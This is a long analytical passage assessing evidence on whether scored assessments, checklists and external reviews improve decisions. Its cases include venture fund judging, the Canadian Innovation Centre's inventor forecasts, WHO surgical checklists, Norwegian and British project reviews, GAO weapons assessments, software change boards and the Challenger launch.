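### Average scores and enthusiastic judges

The way a fund combines its scores can matter a lot, as the accelerator in Fitzgerald and Ray's study, described earlier, shows. At the first stage, nine judges typically scored each applicant, working alone from the same material. Their scores for the same company had a standard deviation of 17 points out of 100. If such scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of nine will be about 25 points above the average and the lowest about 25 points below.

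The fund used each company's average score. If it had used the lowest score instead, almost half of the 120 companies it eventually invested in might never have reached an interview.

Some venture funds let one enthusiastic partner approve an investment. Fitzgerald and Ray cite a survey in which most of the top 50 American venture funds had such a "champion" rule for early investments. Its supporters argue that the best young companies are often outstanding in one respect and flawed in another, so an average score will undervalue them.

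To compare the rules, Fitzgerald and Ray re-ranked the companies by the highest score any judge gave after the final interview. This ranking would have excluded 48 companies the fund chose and included 63 it rejected. The 48 were 11 percentage points less likely to go out of business, but the 63 later had valuations roughly 45% higher.

The fund gave money and training only to the 48 companies, which may explain why more of them survived. The refused companies' higher valuations are the more interesting result, because that help cannot explain them. However, the difference in valuations is significant only at the 10% level, and valuations were available for only 79 of the 111 companies. Leaving out companies without a valuation probably makes a rule that picks more failures look better than it is.

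The fund filled the 12 to 16 places in each intake in order of rank, so researchers could separate the effect of good selection from that of the fund's help by comparing companies just above the cut-off with those just below it. The judges thought these companies about equally good, so any large difference in their later results would probably come from the money and training. Researchers could then allow for that effect when judging how well the scores predicted success.

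The champion rule suits investors who can lose only their stake but may earn many times that amount. It seems much less suitable for a decision like Lisa's, where the gain from a successful factory is limited and a failure could be very expensive.

Fitzgerald and Ray also found that scores from judges who shared a founder's background predicted the company's later performance less well. This suggests that the higher scores these judges gave when working alone reflected favouritism rather than inside knowledge. An organisation could check for this only if it keeps individual scores as well as the committee's verdict.

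### Forecasts for inventors

The Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo evaluated more than 13,000 ideas for new products between 1976 and 2000. An inventor filled in a questionnaire and paid a fee (about US$185 in 1995). An analyst then rated the idea on 37 characteristics, made an overall forecast of whether it would reach the market, and advised the inventor on whether to continue. Inventors chose whether to use the service and whether to follow the advice, but the analysts were independent of them, which made the analysts similar to the administrator that Kahneman and colleagues recommend.

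The analysts combined the 37 ratings in their heads, looking for both critical flaws and strengths. Åstebro and Elhedhli (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Simple Decision Heuristics*, tested whether a simple rule could do this instead. Their rule counts the good and bad ratings separately and forecasts from the two totals. It matched 91.8% of the experts' correct forecasts. It also correctly predicted 86.0% of outcomes for ideas from a different period, which they had not used to build the rule.

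The second figure is more useful because it comes from a test on new cases. But a high rate of correct forecasts can be misleading when most ideas fail. If only one idea in ten reached the market, someone who predicted failure every time would be right 90% of the time. The first figure shows that the rule captured most of what the experts got right, but it leaves out the forecasts the experts got wrong, so it doesn't quite show that the rule was as accurate as they were.

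Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, compared the experts' forecasts for 559 ideas with the actual outcomes. The experts were good at ranking ideas, in that those they preferred were more likely to reach the market. But their forecasts were too optimistic on average and too extreme, with chances too close to 0% or 100%.

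This matters because a ranking alone doesn't tell an inventor whether to continue. Suppose an idea costs $50,000 to develop and would bring in $100,000 if it reached the market. With a 75% chance of reaching the market, the expected profit is $25,000, but with a 40% chance, the expected loss is $10,000, even if it is the best idea the centre has seen all year.

The experts had many of the advantages that supporters of scored assessments want: training, separate ratings, a large library of past reviews, and customers who could go elsewhere if the advice was bad. Åstebro and Koehler think the forecasts were still wrong because the experts concentrated on what distinguished one idea from another and neglected how rarely any new product succeeds. They suggest linking each rating to a probability. For example, if 20% of past ideas with a given rating had reached the market, the forecast for the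 next idea with that rating would be 20%. This adds an outside view to the scores, and any organisation with enough past cases could do it with little effort.

There is other evidence that people are better at choosing what to rate than at combining the ratings. Åstebro and Koehler describe a study from 2000 in which 51 experienced venture capitalists predicted how early-stage projects would turn out. A model that gave every factor the same weight was right 60% of the time. The venture capitalists' average accuracy was between 17.1% and 39.5%, and only one of them did as well as the model. In older research on other kinds of judgement, even models with random weights beat the experts in all five datasets. These results challenge the protocol of Lovallo and his co-authors, which leaves the final combination of ratings to intuition.

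Accurate forecasts would not show that the centre's list improved inventors' choices, because the analysts gave their forecasts to the inventors, some of whom presumably gave up when the forecast was bad. An abandoned idea will not reach the market, so a bad forecast comes true whether or not the idea was any good. Testing a rule on ideas from a later period doesn't solve this problem, because those inventors received advice too.

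The centre could have measured the benefit of its advice by randomly delaying it for some inventors, then comparing how much money the two groups lost on ideas that failed and how many good ideas they dropped. The average inventor had already spent about 6,600 Canadian dollars on research and development by the time of the evaluation, so advice that stopped further spending on a hopeless idea could easily have been worth the fee.

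### Readiness scores for construction projects

A construction team can often fix the problems that a checklist reveals. The Project Definition Rating Index is a scored checklist that measures how completely a team has defined a project before detailed design begins. The Construction Industry Institute, a research organisation at the University of Texas at Austin, introduced it in the 1990s. The version for industrial plants has 70 elements, such as the site's location and the list of equipment. The project team rates each element, and the weighted ratings add up to a maximum of 1,000 points, with lower scores for better-defined projects. The usual advice is to score below 200 before going ahead.

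Projects with good scores have tended to have smaller cost overruns and shorter delays. As in the McKinsey survey, this evidence is less convincing where people supplied the scores after the project had finished, because they already knew how it had gone. Scores from before construction are better evidence, but they may partly reflect how difficult the project is. For example, a company building its fourth identical warehouse will find it easy to define the project and will probably finish on time whether or not it uses a checklist.

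Still, it is easier to see how this list could improve results than how a fund's scores could. A team that rates its knowledge of the site as poor can commission a survey, and so avoid redesigning the foundations halfway through construction. The benefit comes from doing the missing work, so it depends on the team rating itself honestly.

If a company required a score below 200 for approval, teams could reach the threshold by rating their own projects generously. The scores would then predict overruns less well than they did when approval didn't depend on them. The company could check for this by having an outsider rescore a random sample of projects just before approval, and later comparing both sets of scores with the actual costs and delays.

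## Compulsory checklists and reviews in surgery and public projects

Kahneman and colleagues cited surgery as evidence that checklists work. It is by far the best-measured case, because hospitals perform thousands of operations and know within weeks which patients have died. Several governments also made the checklist compulsory, so researchers can see whether it works as well when hospitals have to use it.

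The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items in three parts. Before the anaesthetic ("sign in"), the team confirms the patient's identity and allergies. Just before the first cut ("time out"), everyone pauses to confirm which operation they are about to do. Before the patient leaves the room ("sign out"), the team counts the instruments and sponges. A team member, often a nurse, reads out the questions. This is a content checklist, and only the first two parts come before the decision to operate.

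The administrator therefore belongs to the team she is checking, which breaks Kahneman and colleagues' rule about independence. That probably matters less here than in Lisa's company, because nobody on the surgical team benefits from an error such as operating on the wrong knee.

### From eight hospitals to a whole province

Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle and London to rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* reports that major complications in the same study fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

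Later accounts sometimes make this study sound stronger than it was. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, from a Chilean hospital, reports that deaths fell by 53%, but they fell by 47%, to 53% of their earlier level. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* calls the study randomised, but every hospital went from not using the checklist to using it.

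A much larger test came from Ontario, which from July 2010 required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each adopted a checklist, covering 109,341 patients before and 106,360 after. Complications barely changed, and deaths fell by a small amount that could have been due to chance.

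South Carolina used persuasion rather than compulsion. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* (2017), describe a voluntary twelve-part programme that was open to every hospital in the state that performed surgery. Each participating hospital formed a leadership team that included doctors and executives. By the end of 2013, 14 hospitals had completed the programme. Haynes and another group of colleagues (2017) compared them with the state's 44 other hospitals.

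| | Use of the checklist | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | Introduced by researchers | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario | Hospitals had to report use | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| South Carolina, completed the programme | Voluntary | 3.38% | 2.84% | – | – |
| South Carolina, other hospitals | No completed programme | 3.50% | 3.71% | – | – |

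Death rates are not comparable between places because the studies included different operations and counted deaths over different periods. In South Carolina, the death rate fell by 0.54 percentage points in the hospitals that completed the programme and rose by 0.21 points in the others. The difference, 0.75 points, is about 22% of the starting rate.

### What hospitals record and what observers see

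Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but direct observation elsewhere suggests that such reports are unreliable. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* used video from an operating room to check 45 planned gynaecological operations in 2021. The patients' electronic records showed that staff had completed 89% of the checklist items, but the video showed that they had completed 47%.

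Compliance in the same operations looks excellent or poor depending on the measure. The team held the sign-in and the time-out every time, so a hospital that recorded only whether these pauses took place would report 100%. The team held the sign-out in 80% of the operations, and on average 76% of the people in the room stopped what they were doing for the checklist. The study covered one room, and reviewers may have missed items checked quietly, but this is unlikely to account for a gap of 42 percentage points.

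Researchers found a similar problem in Colorado, where hospitals described the checklist as standard practice. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* reports that, in 854 direct observations at ten hospitals, teams often did not fully follow the checklist, and that compliance varied by surgical specialty. According to the Chilean study, more than 4,100 hospitals worldwide had introduced the checklist, but only 1,790 were actively using it.

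Hospitals still tend to measure how faithfully teams follow the checklist by asking staff. In *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland* (Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach, 2022), twelve hospitals recorded whether teams had carried out each of the checklist's three parts, for at least 200 operations per site. Such records can identify a hospital that skips the sign-out, but they can't distinguish a careful sign-out from one in which a nurse reads the questions aloud while the surgeon takes off his gloves.

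### Why the results differ

The most common explanation for Ontario's disappointing result is that the checklist was introduced poorly. The province told hospitals to report their use of the checklist but did not require staff training like that in South Carolina's programme. If Ontario's teams completed only about half of the items, as in the video study, the results do not measure how well the checklist works when teams use it properly.

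But that explanation supports the checklist more than it supports the policy of requiring it. A government considering a requirement needs to know its overall effect, including the effect of people who comply only on paper, and Ontario's result is the relevant evidence for that. *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery* describes a similar approach in England and Wales, where a safety agency alert required every hospital to introduce the checklist by February 2010.

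The original result may also have been exaggerated. The 2009 study by Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, and staff knew that researchers were watching them. The death rate in the high-income hospitals fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from the poorer hospitals, where more could go wrong and teams had probably been skipping more of the basic steps. Ontario's hospitals resembled the richer group, so one would expect a smaller effect there.

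Other changes in medicine could also have reduced deaths. A Scottish study by Ramsay and colleagues, included in the 2024 review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, helps to test this. It covers several years and includes patients who did not have surgery. Before the checklist, the death rate among surgical patients was falling by 0.003 percentage points a year. It fell by 0.069 points a year while hospitals introduced the checklist and by 0.019 points a year afterwards. Death rates among other patients showed no similar improvement, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals is an unlikely explanation. However, hospitals introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme, so other changes to surgery may have contributed.

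The best evidence against this kind of confounding comes from Norway. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist in two hospitals, one surgical specialty at a time and in random order, so that those still waiting could serve as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, though this drop could have been due to chance.

Studies of deaths need to be very large because few patients die. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 1.5% to 0.8%, researchers need about 3,600 patients before the checklist is introduced and as many after. Many studies are much smaller. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization*, a review of 25 studies, includes one of 965 orthopaedic patients in Britain. Deaths fell from 1.9% to 1.6% and complications from 8.5% to 7.6%, but neither fall was statistically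 significant, so the study provides almost no evidence about whether the checklist saves lives.

Low statistical power is a weaker explanation for the Ontario result. On a simple comparison that ignores differences between hospitals, the study had a good chance of detecting a fall in deaths of 14% or more. It could easily have missed a fall of 5% or 10%, which would still mean many lives saved across a province, but it would not have missed one of 47%. Urbach and colleagues' margin of error ranges from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. A similar calculation for the eight hospitals gives a fall of roughly 17% to 65%, so the two results are just about compatible if the true effect is a fall of between 17% and 20%.

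Results from small subgroups can also make a checklist look more effective than it is. In an American study in the same review, the surgical infection rate barely changed overall, from 3.13% to 2.96%. It fell from 24.1% to 11.5% among bowel patients but rose from 7.4% to 13.9% among heart patients. Only the bowel result was statistically significant, and one significant result is not surprising with so many specialties to examine.

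South Carolina's results are open to self-selection bias because hospitals volunteered for the programme. Deaths were following similar trends in both groups of hospitals beforehand, which is reassuring. But the 14 hospitals also completed all twelve parts of the programme, and hospitals whose managers can do that are probably improving other things too. A fairer comparison would count every hospital that signed up, including those that did not finish.

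A surgical checklist probably reduces complications, and may well reduce deaths, when a hospital trains its teams and they use it seriously. A rule requiring hospitals to use one achieves much less by itself.

### Norway's external reviews

Norway's government has outsiders review its large public investments. NTNU, the Norwegian university that studies these reviews, describes the current rules in *The quality assurance scheme*. The rules cover public projects with an expected budget above NOK 1 billion (roughly US$100 million), or NOK 300 million for digital projects. The oil and gas sector is exempt, as are state-owned companies that are responsible for their own investments.

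A project such as a new road goes through two reviews:

1. **The ministry makes its case.** It describes the problem, the needs, the overall strategy and requirements, and the possible solutions. It then compares the alternatives in a cost-benefit analysis.
2. **Consultants review the concept.** They check whether the document is consistent and whether the alternatives make full use of the possibilities. They also do their own cost-benefit and uncertainty analyses and rank the alternatives.
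3. **The Cabinet decides** whether to start detailed planning, and for which alternative.
4. **The ministry plans the project.** It prepares a complete cost estimate, a management plan, at least two contract strategies and an updated cost-benefit analysis. It must also document what has changed since the first review.
5. **Consultants review the cost and the plan.** This usually takes two to five months. They make their own estimate of the uncertainty in the total cost and recommend a budget.
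6. **Parliament decides** whether to fund the project.

The review is compulsory, but Cabinet and Parliament are free to ignore the consultants' recommendations. The consultants can still delay a project, because the second review stops if the ministry responsible for the project has not supplied enough information. That ministry buys the review in cooperation with the Ministry of Finance, and must use one of seven groups of consultants that have an agreement with the Ministry of Finance. This makes the consultants more independent than a firm that ministry found for itself, though they may still want the ministry's next contract.

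Norway's compulsory review of public projects is considerably more demanding than the twelve-question checklist from Kahneman and colleagues. They advised an executive in one of their examples to recalculate doubtful figures using another method, and Norway pays someone to do this for every project it reviews. The first review also comes before anyone has spent much on detailed plans, when it is still fairly easy to choose a railway instead of a road.

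The government normally gives the agency that runs the project a P50 budget, which has a stated 50% chance of covering the cost. Parliament approves a larger P85 budget, which has a stated 85% chance, and the ministry controls the difference. Suppose the cost of a road follows a normal distribution with a mean of NOK 1 billion and a standard deviation of NOK 200 million. The P50 budget is then NOK 1 billion and the P85 budget is about NOK 1.21 billion.

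If the probabilities are right, about 15% of projects should exceed the larger budget. NTNU's researchers have found that roughly 20% of the completed projects did. With a few dozen projects, the difference could be chance. Staying within budget this often is impressive for large public projects.

It is harder to say how much of this improvement the reviews caused. In the 1990s a government committee found overruns in most of the eleven large projects it examined, but the government presumably chose those projects because it was already worried about overruns. Odeck (2004) found that 620 Norwegian road projects from 1992 to 1995 cost on average 7.9% more than estimated, with individual results ranging from 59% under to 183% over. Most of these projects were much smaller than the ones the scheme covers, and the smaller projects tended to have the larger overruns.

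A government can also reduce overruns by approving bigger budgets. In the example above, adding 21% to the budget reduces the chance of an overrun from 50% to 15%, even if construction doesn't improve. Comparing final costs with the P85 budget is therefore a lenient test. The P50 budget is a better benchmark, since half of the projects should finish below it and half above. Withholding the reserve from the agency is a sensible precaution, because an agency that has the full amount will probably spend it.

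The scheme has less influence on projects before their budgets are set. Welde and Odeck (2017) found that cost estimates for Norwegian road projects rose far more during early planning than after Parliament had approved them. The Cabinet may therefore choose a road because its early cost estimate is low. Parliament may later approve a realistic budget for it, and the project would then show no overrun even though the road was no longer the best option.

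There is much less evidence on whether Norway now chooses better projects. Volden (2018) evaluated 20 completed Norwegian projects and judged most of them successful, especially in their delivery. She suggests that the external reviews may have helped. But she had no similar unreviewed projects to compare them with, and the alternatives the government rejected were never built. Samset and colleagues (2014) found that ministries' early appraisals often considered only a narrow range of solutions, so the consultants may have been ranking alternatives that were already rather similar.

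Norway does at least have a way to improve its forecasts, because the consultants must send their data to NTNU's database in a standard format after each review. Later reviewers can use the data to take an outside view, and researchers could use them to check whether the consultants' own estimates were more accurate than the ministry's.

### British gateways and uplifts

The United Kingdom introduced gateway reviews around 2000. A small team from outside the project spends a few days interviewing the people involved at each important stage, from the first strategic case, through the business case and the investment decision, to the benefits after the project has opened. The team then gives a red, amber or green rating and makes recommendations to the senior responsible owner, the official accountable for the project.

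A central government body chose the reviewers for high-risk projects, while departments could organise reviews of low-risk projects with their own staff. This saves the central body money, but it depends on someone judging the risk correctly before the review that might have revealed it. Many reviewers are civil servants from other departments. They may be more sympathetic to a struggling colleague than an outsider would be, but they will also know where such projects usually go wrong.

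The reports from the early reviews were confidential, and departments could ignore their advice. In *Assurance for high risk projects* (2010), the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, found that central government had no clear mandate for these reviews and made too little use of their lessons. In 2011 the prime minister made central reviews compulsory for major projects and linked them to Treasury approval. The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority has been responsible for them since April 2025.

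The reviewers still cannot stop a project themselves. In 2023 they gave the first phase of High Speed 2, a new railway between London and the Midlands, a red rating, which means that successful delivery appears unachievable. Construction continued. The government had already spent so much that finishing the line may have been the better choice, but the case also shows that a rating can achieve little once a project is under way.

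The optimism uplift is a more mechanical remedy. A department estimates the cost of a project in the normal way and then adds a percentage based on how far similar projects have exceeded their estimates. The Treasury adopted such uplifts in 2003, after consultants had found that the capital costs of 50 large public projects exceeded the estimates by an average of 47%. The next year, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI prepared a more detailed set for the Department for Transport, using about 250 earlier projects:

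| Type of project | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Railways | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |

A railway with an estimated cost of £1 billion would therefore need a budget of £1.4 billion for an even chance of staying within it, and £1.57 billion for an 80% chance. This is the simplest form of the outside view. The project team does not have to agree that it is being optimistic or answer questions about its reasoning.

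Evaluations suggest that uplifts have helped less than their simplicity might lead one to expect. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, concluded that British experience had fallen short of what the method's supporters had claimed. In 2020, for example, the National Audit Office reported that the first phase of High Speed 2 could cost between £31 billion and £40 billion in 2015 prices, when the available funding, which already included a large contingency, was £27.1 billion.

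An uplift can prove too small because it corrects only the average error of past projects. The railways in the 2004 figures were mostly smaller than High Speed 2 and may have been easier to build. People also respond to the correction. If a team knows that the Treasury will add 40%, it can leave some costs out of its own estimate to keep the total affordable. Later teams may also treat the uplift as money to spend. Both responses are possible within the rules, and either would make the uplift look too small in retrospect.

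An uplift can also be accurate without improving the choice among projects of the same type. Raising every railway estimate by 40% makes railways look worse compared with roads, which may be an improvement, but it leaves the ranking of railways by cost unchanged. Someone still has to examine the individual estimates to find any that were unusually optimistic.

The government will struggle to learn whether its reviews and uplifts produce better investments. An official analysis in 2019 found that only 8% of the £432 billion it was spending on major projects went to projects with robust plans for evaluating their results. A department can therefore usually tell whether a hospital opened on time, but not whether it was worth building.

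### American weapons programmes

For more than twenty years, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has compared weapons programmes with a list of good practices on what a programme should know before three decisions. Before starting development, it should have shown that its most important technologies work in a realistic environment and have completed a preliminary design review. Before building test versions, it should have finished at least 90% of its engineering drawings and tested a complete prototype. Before production, it should have shown that it can manufacture the weapon reliably.

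GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020) compares the results of 21 programmes that had already reached production. Three of the eight practices had a statistically significant relationship with costs or delays:

| Practice | Change in unit cost, with the practice | Change in unit cost, without it | Schedule growth, with the practice | Schedule growth, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
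| Design review before development | −13.1% | 33.6% | 11.6% | 46.3% |
| 90% of drawings finished in time | −5.5% | 45.1% | 10.3% | 50.3% |
| Complete prototype tested in time | – | – | 13.3% | 43.2% |

A weapon with an original unit cost of $100 million would cost $87 million in an average programme that completed the design review first, and $134 million in one that did not. If completing the review first caused this difference, it would save $47 million per weapon.

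There are several reasons to doubt that the practices improved the outcomes. GAO calls its analysis exploratory. Simple weapons are easier to design early and easier to build on budget, so the practices may partly reflect how straightforward a programme was. All 21 programmes in the analysis had reached production, so it leaves out any that the Department of Defense cancelled because the review or the prototype went badly. Those cancellations could be one of the most valuable results of a gate.

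The cost measure is also a little misleading, because unit cost includes a share of the development cost. Suppose a missile costs $2 billion to develop and $1 million per unit to manufacture. If the department buys 2,000, the unit cost is $2 million. If it later buys 4,000 instead, the unit cost falls by 25% to $1.5 million, even if design reviews saved nothing. The Air Force made a change like this between 2018 and 2019, when it more than doubled the number of one type of air-launched missile it planned to buy. The schedule figures do not have this problem, and they support the same conclusion.

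The list of successful practices is also unstable because it is based on so few programmes. The previous year's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (GAO, 2019), which covered 17 programmes, identified early demonstration of the technologies but not the prototype test. Early demonstration was no longer significant when GAO added four more programmes. GAO used a 90% confidence level, so about one comparison in ten would look significant by chance. Five significant results out of sixteen is more than chance would usually produce, but the comparisons all use the same few programmes, so they are not independent tests. The design review and the finished drawings were significant in both analyses, which makes them the most credible.

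The law makes one of these practices compulsory. Since 2009 it has generally prohibited a major programme from starting development until the official who approves it has received and assessed a preliminary design review, although the official can waive this requirement in some circumstances. In 2020 GAO found that fewer than half of 42 programmes had completed the review before development. Only 11 of the 42 were older than the law, so at least 11 others seem to have started without the review even though the law applied to them.

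GAO is independent of the Department of Defense and funded by Congress, but it can only publish findings and make recommendations, not stop a programme. That power belongs to officials inside the department. The 2019 assessment describes how most oversight had moved from the defence secretary's office to the military services that run the programmes. In the terms used for Lisa's company, this moved the administrator closer to the recommending team.

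The department has also created a faster route, the "middle tier", for programmes that should finish within five years, and these are generally exempt from the traditional process. In December 2019 it began to require certain business-case documents for the largest of them. GAO reviewed 13 programmes, nearly all of which had started before this rule. It found that most had lacked some or all of the documents at the start but had since made good progress in getting them approved. A business case approved after a programme has started may still help its managers, but it cannot improve the decision to start.

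More recent results for this route are discouraging. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) examined seven former middle-tier programmes that had begun with immature technology, and none was ready for production or use when its time on the route ended. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that 18 of the 40 programmes that had joined the route since 2018 began with immature technology, and that the department's policy still does not clearly require programmes to begin with mature technology. GAO recommended such a requirement in July 2026, and the department agreed.

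The US Department of Defense has agreed to many recommendations over the years, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2021) found that most major programmes were still not following the recommended practices. The 2023 edition found that programmes were still making investment decisions without enough knowledge. The average time to deliver a new weapon's first capability rose from 10 years in 2020 to more than 12 in 2026.

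Some of its responses also look like compliance on paper. In 2025 GAO recommended that the services check whether future programmes planned to follow its practices. The Air Force added a slide about this to the template for its strategy reviews, the Space Force added a similar one, and GAO recorded the recommendation as implemented. The slide may prompt a useful discussion, or it may be filled in as routinely as the surgical records that listed 89% of items as complete. To find out, someone would have to observe the meetings and see whether a bad answer ever delays a programme.

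GAO could also make its case for mature technology much stronger by comparing the seven failures in the 2025 assessment with the 22 programmes that joined the middle tier without immature technology. The failures show that starting early often goes badly, but ambitious programmes might struggle whenever they start. If most of the 22 deliver working weapons on time, and they were attempting something about as difficult, the department will have a good reason to enforce the rule it has now accepted.

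## Release decisions in software, spaceflight and military aviation

Lisa could refuse the new factory before her company had spent much on it, but by the time of a release decision, the developer has usually spent most of the money and announced a date. Refusal normally means delay. The recommending team can calculate what the delay would cost, but often has to guess at the danger of going ahead. Much of the harm from a bad release may also fall on people outside the company.

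Suppose a month's delay costs a company $10 million and removes a 1% chance of an accident that does $5 billion of harm. The delay is worth it overall because it prevents $50 million of expected harm. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the harm, its own expected loss from the accident is $5 million, so it saves money on average by releasing on time.

### Outside approval of software changes

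As a safeguard, many companies require someone outside the team to approve changes to their software before release. The approver may be a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee that reviews proposed changes. The best-known evidence on this practice comes from DORA, a research programme that surveys people who work in software and has belonged to Google since 2018.

DORA's founders, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reported the early results in their book *Accelerate* (2018), using more than 23,000 survey responses from 2014 to 2017. Respondents described their approval process and reported how long a change took to reach users, how often they released changes, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and what share of changes failed. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes the main finding that outside approval was correlated with worse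 performance on the first three measures and had no correlation with the share of changes that failed. In a longer extract from Vinta Software, Forsgren, Humble and Kim call outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all".

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports similar results from its 2019 survey. Companies also performed better when their staff clearly understood how to get a change approved, even if the process was traditional. DORA recommends peer review backed by automated tests, with a colleague checking each change while the team is still working on it.

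These are correlations between respondents' reports about their own workplaces, so they don't show that boards are useless. Octopus Deploy notes that companies sometimes set up a board after a series of failures. If a board cut a company's failure rate from 20% to 10%, the company would look no better in a survey than one that had always had a 10% rate without a board.

The share of changes that fail can also be a misleading measure. DORA argues that slow approval leads teams to release changes in larger batches, which are more likely to fail, and says its data support this. But a large batch can fail more often even if the board is catching faults. Suppose a team makes 20 changes, each with an independent 2% chance of a serious fault, and a board would catch half of the faults:

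| | Chance of a fault per change | Number of releases | Chance that a release fails | Expected failed releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No board, changes released separately | 2% | 20 | 2% | 0.40 |
| Board, changes released together | 1% | 1 | 18% | 0.18 |

The team with the board has a failure rate nine times as high but fewer than half as many failures, though each failure may be harder to fix because the team has to work out which of the 20 changes caused it. The measure also counts a slow web page and the loss of customers' records as one failure each.

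Other evidence suggests that the main mistake is sending every change to a board. In a separate survey, Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that doing so had no correlation with failure rates, but that effective change management was associated with much better availability. Companies with reliable systems may simply have been more willing to describe their change management as effective.

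Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* describes a review in which Britain's financial regulator found that firms with frequent releases had more success with their changes. The regulator also found that boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed. The boards may have been a formality, or teams may have fixed problems before the meeting, much as loan committees in the Colombian trial worked harder when they expected a credit score.

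DORA would keep boards for decisions that trade speed against business risk. Launching a new product is probably more like those decisions than like the routine changes that make up most of DORA's data.

### Google's launch checklist

Google has used reviewers from outside the development team for its launches. It defines a launch as any new code that makes a visible change for users, and there can be 70 a week. In 2004 it set up a small full-time team of launch coordination engineers, who took developers through a checklist and signed off launches they considered safe. According to Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, these engineers had an incentive to put reliability first because they belonged to the department responsible for it. Their role was fairly close to that of the independent administrator Kahneman and colleagues recommend, although Google also expected them to speed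 up launches.

Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from about 2005, is a content checklist. If a new service stores data permanently, for example, the developers must set up backups. It also includes a warning not to crash the mail servers by sending yourself email alerts, presumably because someone had done so. Google wants a good reason for every question, ideally a previous launch disaster, and at one point adding a question required a vice president's approval.

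Basing checklist questions on past disasters protects questions that staff might vote to remove, but it doesn't help with failures that have never happened. Before launching Android, its phone software, Google had little experience with products it couldn't fix from its own servers within hours, so its engineers had to consult mobile specialists and work out new questions from first principles.

Google's launch review team averaged five people and handled more than 1,500 launches in three and a half years, partly by giving low-risk launches an almost trivial checklist. A launch qualified if, for example, it needed no new server program and would raise traffic by less than 10%. By 2008 these launches made up 30% of reviews. Even so, by 2009 the difficulty of launching a small service at Google "had become a legend", and the company accepts that engineers under pressure will try to avoid a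 process they find burdensome. Kirsch (2017), in *Reliable Launches at Scale*, reports that the company later turned the checklist into a self-service tool. He also credits it with making review results reproducible, which would mean less noise.

This is Google's account of its own practice, and it does not compare failure rates with and without the checklist. It is compatible with DORA's findings, since Google's reviewers knew the systems well and spent less time on low-risk launches.

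Google could also tolerate some missed faults. It usually installs new software on a few machines first, watches them, and reverses the change if something goes wrong, which is not possible with a rocket.

### Challenger: a doubt that stopped at the third level

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had followed its formal readiness review but that the decision to launch was flawed.

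The review had four levels. Contractors certified their equipment in writing at Level IV, and NASA's project managers reviewed it at Level III. The shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, was at Level II. The associate administrator for space flight, Jesse Moore, chaired the final review at Level I.

The papers for this flight were several inches thick and did not mention the O-ring problem. NASA had known since 1982 that the seal had no backup and that its failure could destroy the shuttle. After damage on a 1985 flight, NASA placed a constraint on further launches, but Lawrence Mulloy, the Level III manager for the boosters, waived it six times in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers. The booster project had also stopped treating O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it sent Aldrich's office no anomaly reports about it. Mulloy and his colleagues seem to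 have believed that the seals had an ample safety margin.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, raised the doubt again the day before the launch, when they learned how cold the night would be. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), their lowest temperature on any previous flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C).

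Mulloy disputed the engineers' reasoning. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Two of its engineers continued to argue against the launch. A senior executive then said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives made the final decision, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching.

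NASA's Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. He was in effect asking the recommending team Kahneman and colleagues' question about dissent, but he asked it on an open line, after the engineers' own bosses had overruled them. The advice to seek out dissenters privately would have been much more useful.

Around 11:30 that night, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea, but did not tell him about the O-rings. Mulloy considered the O-ring issue a Level III matter that they had already resolved, and Reinartz confirmed to the Commission that he had decided not to take it to Level II. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known about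 the temperature limit.

### Who had to prove what

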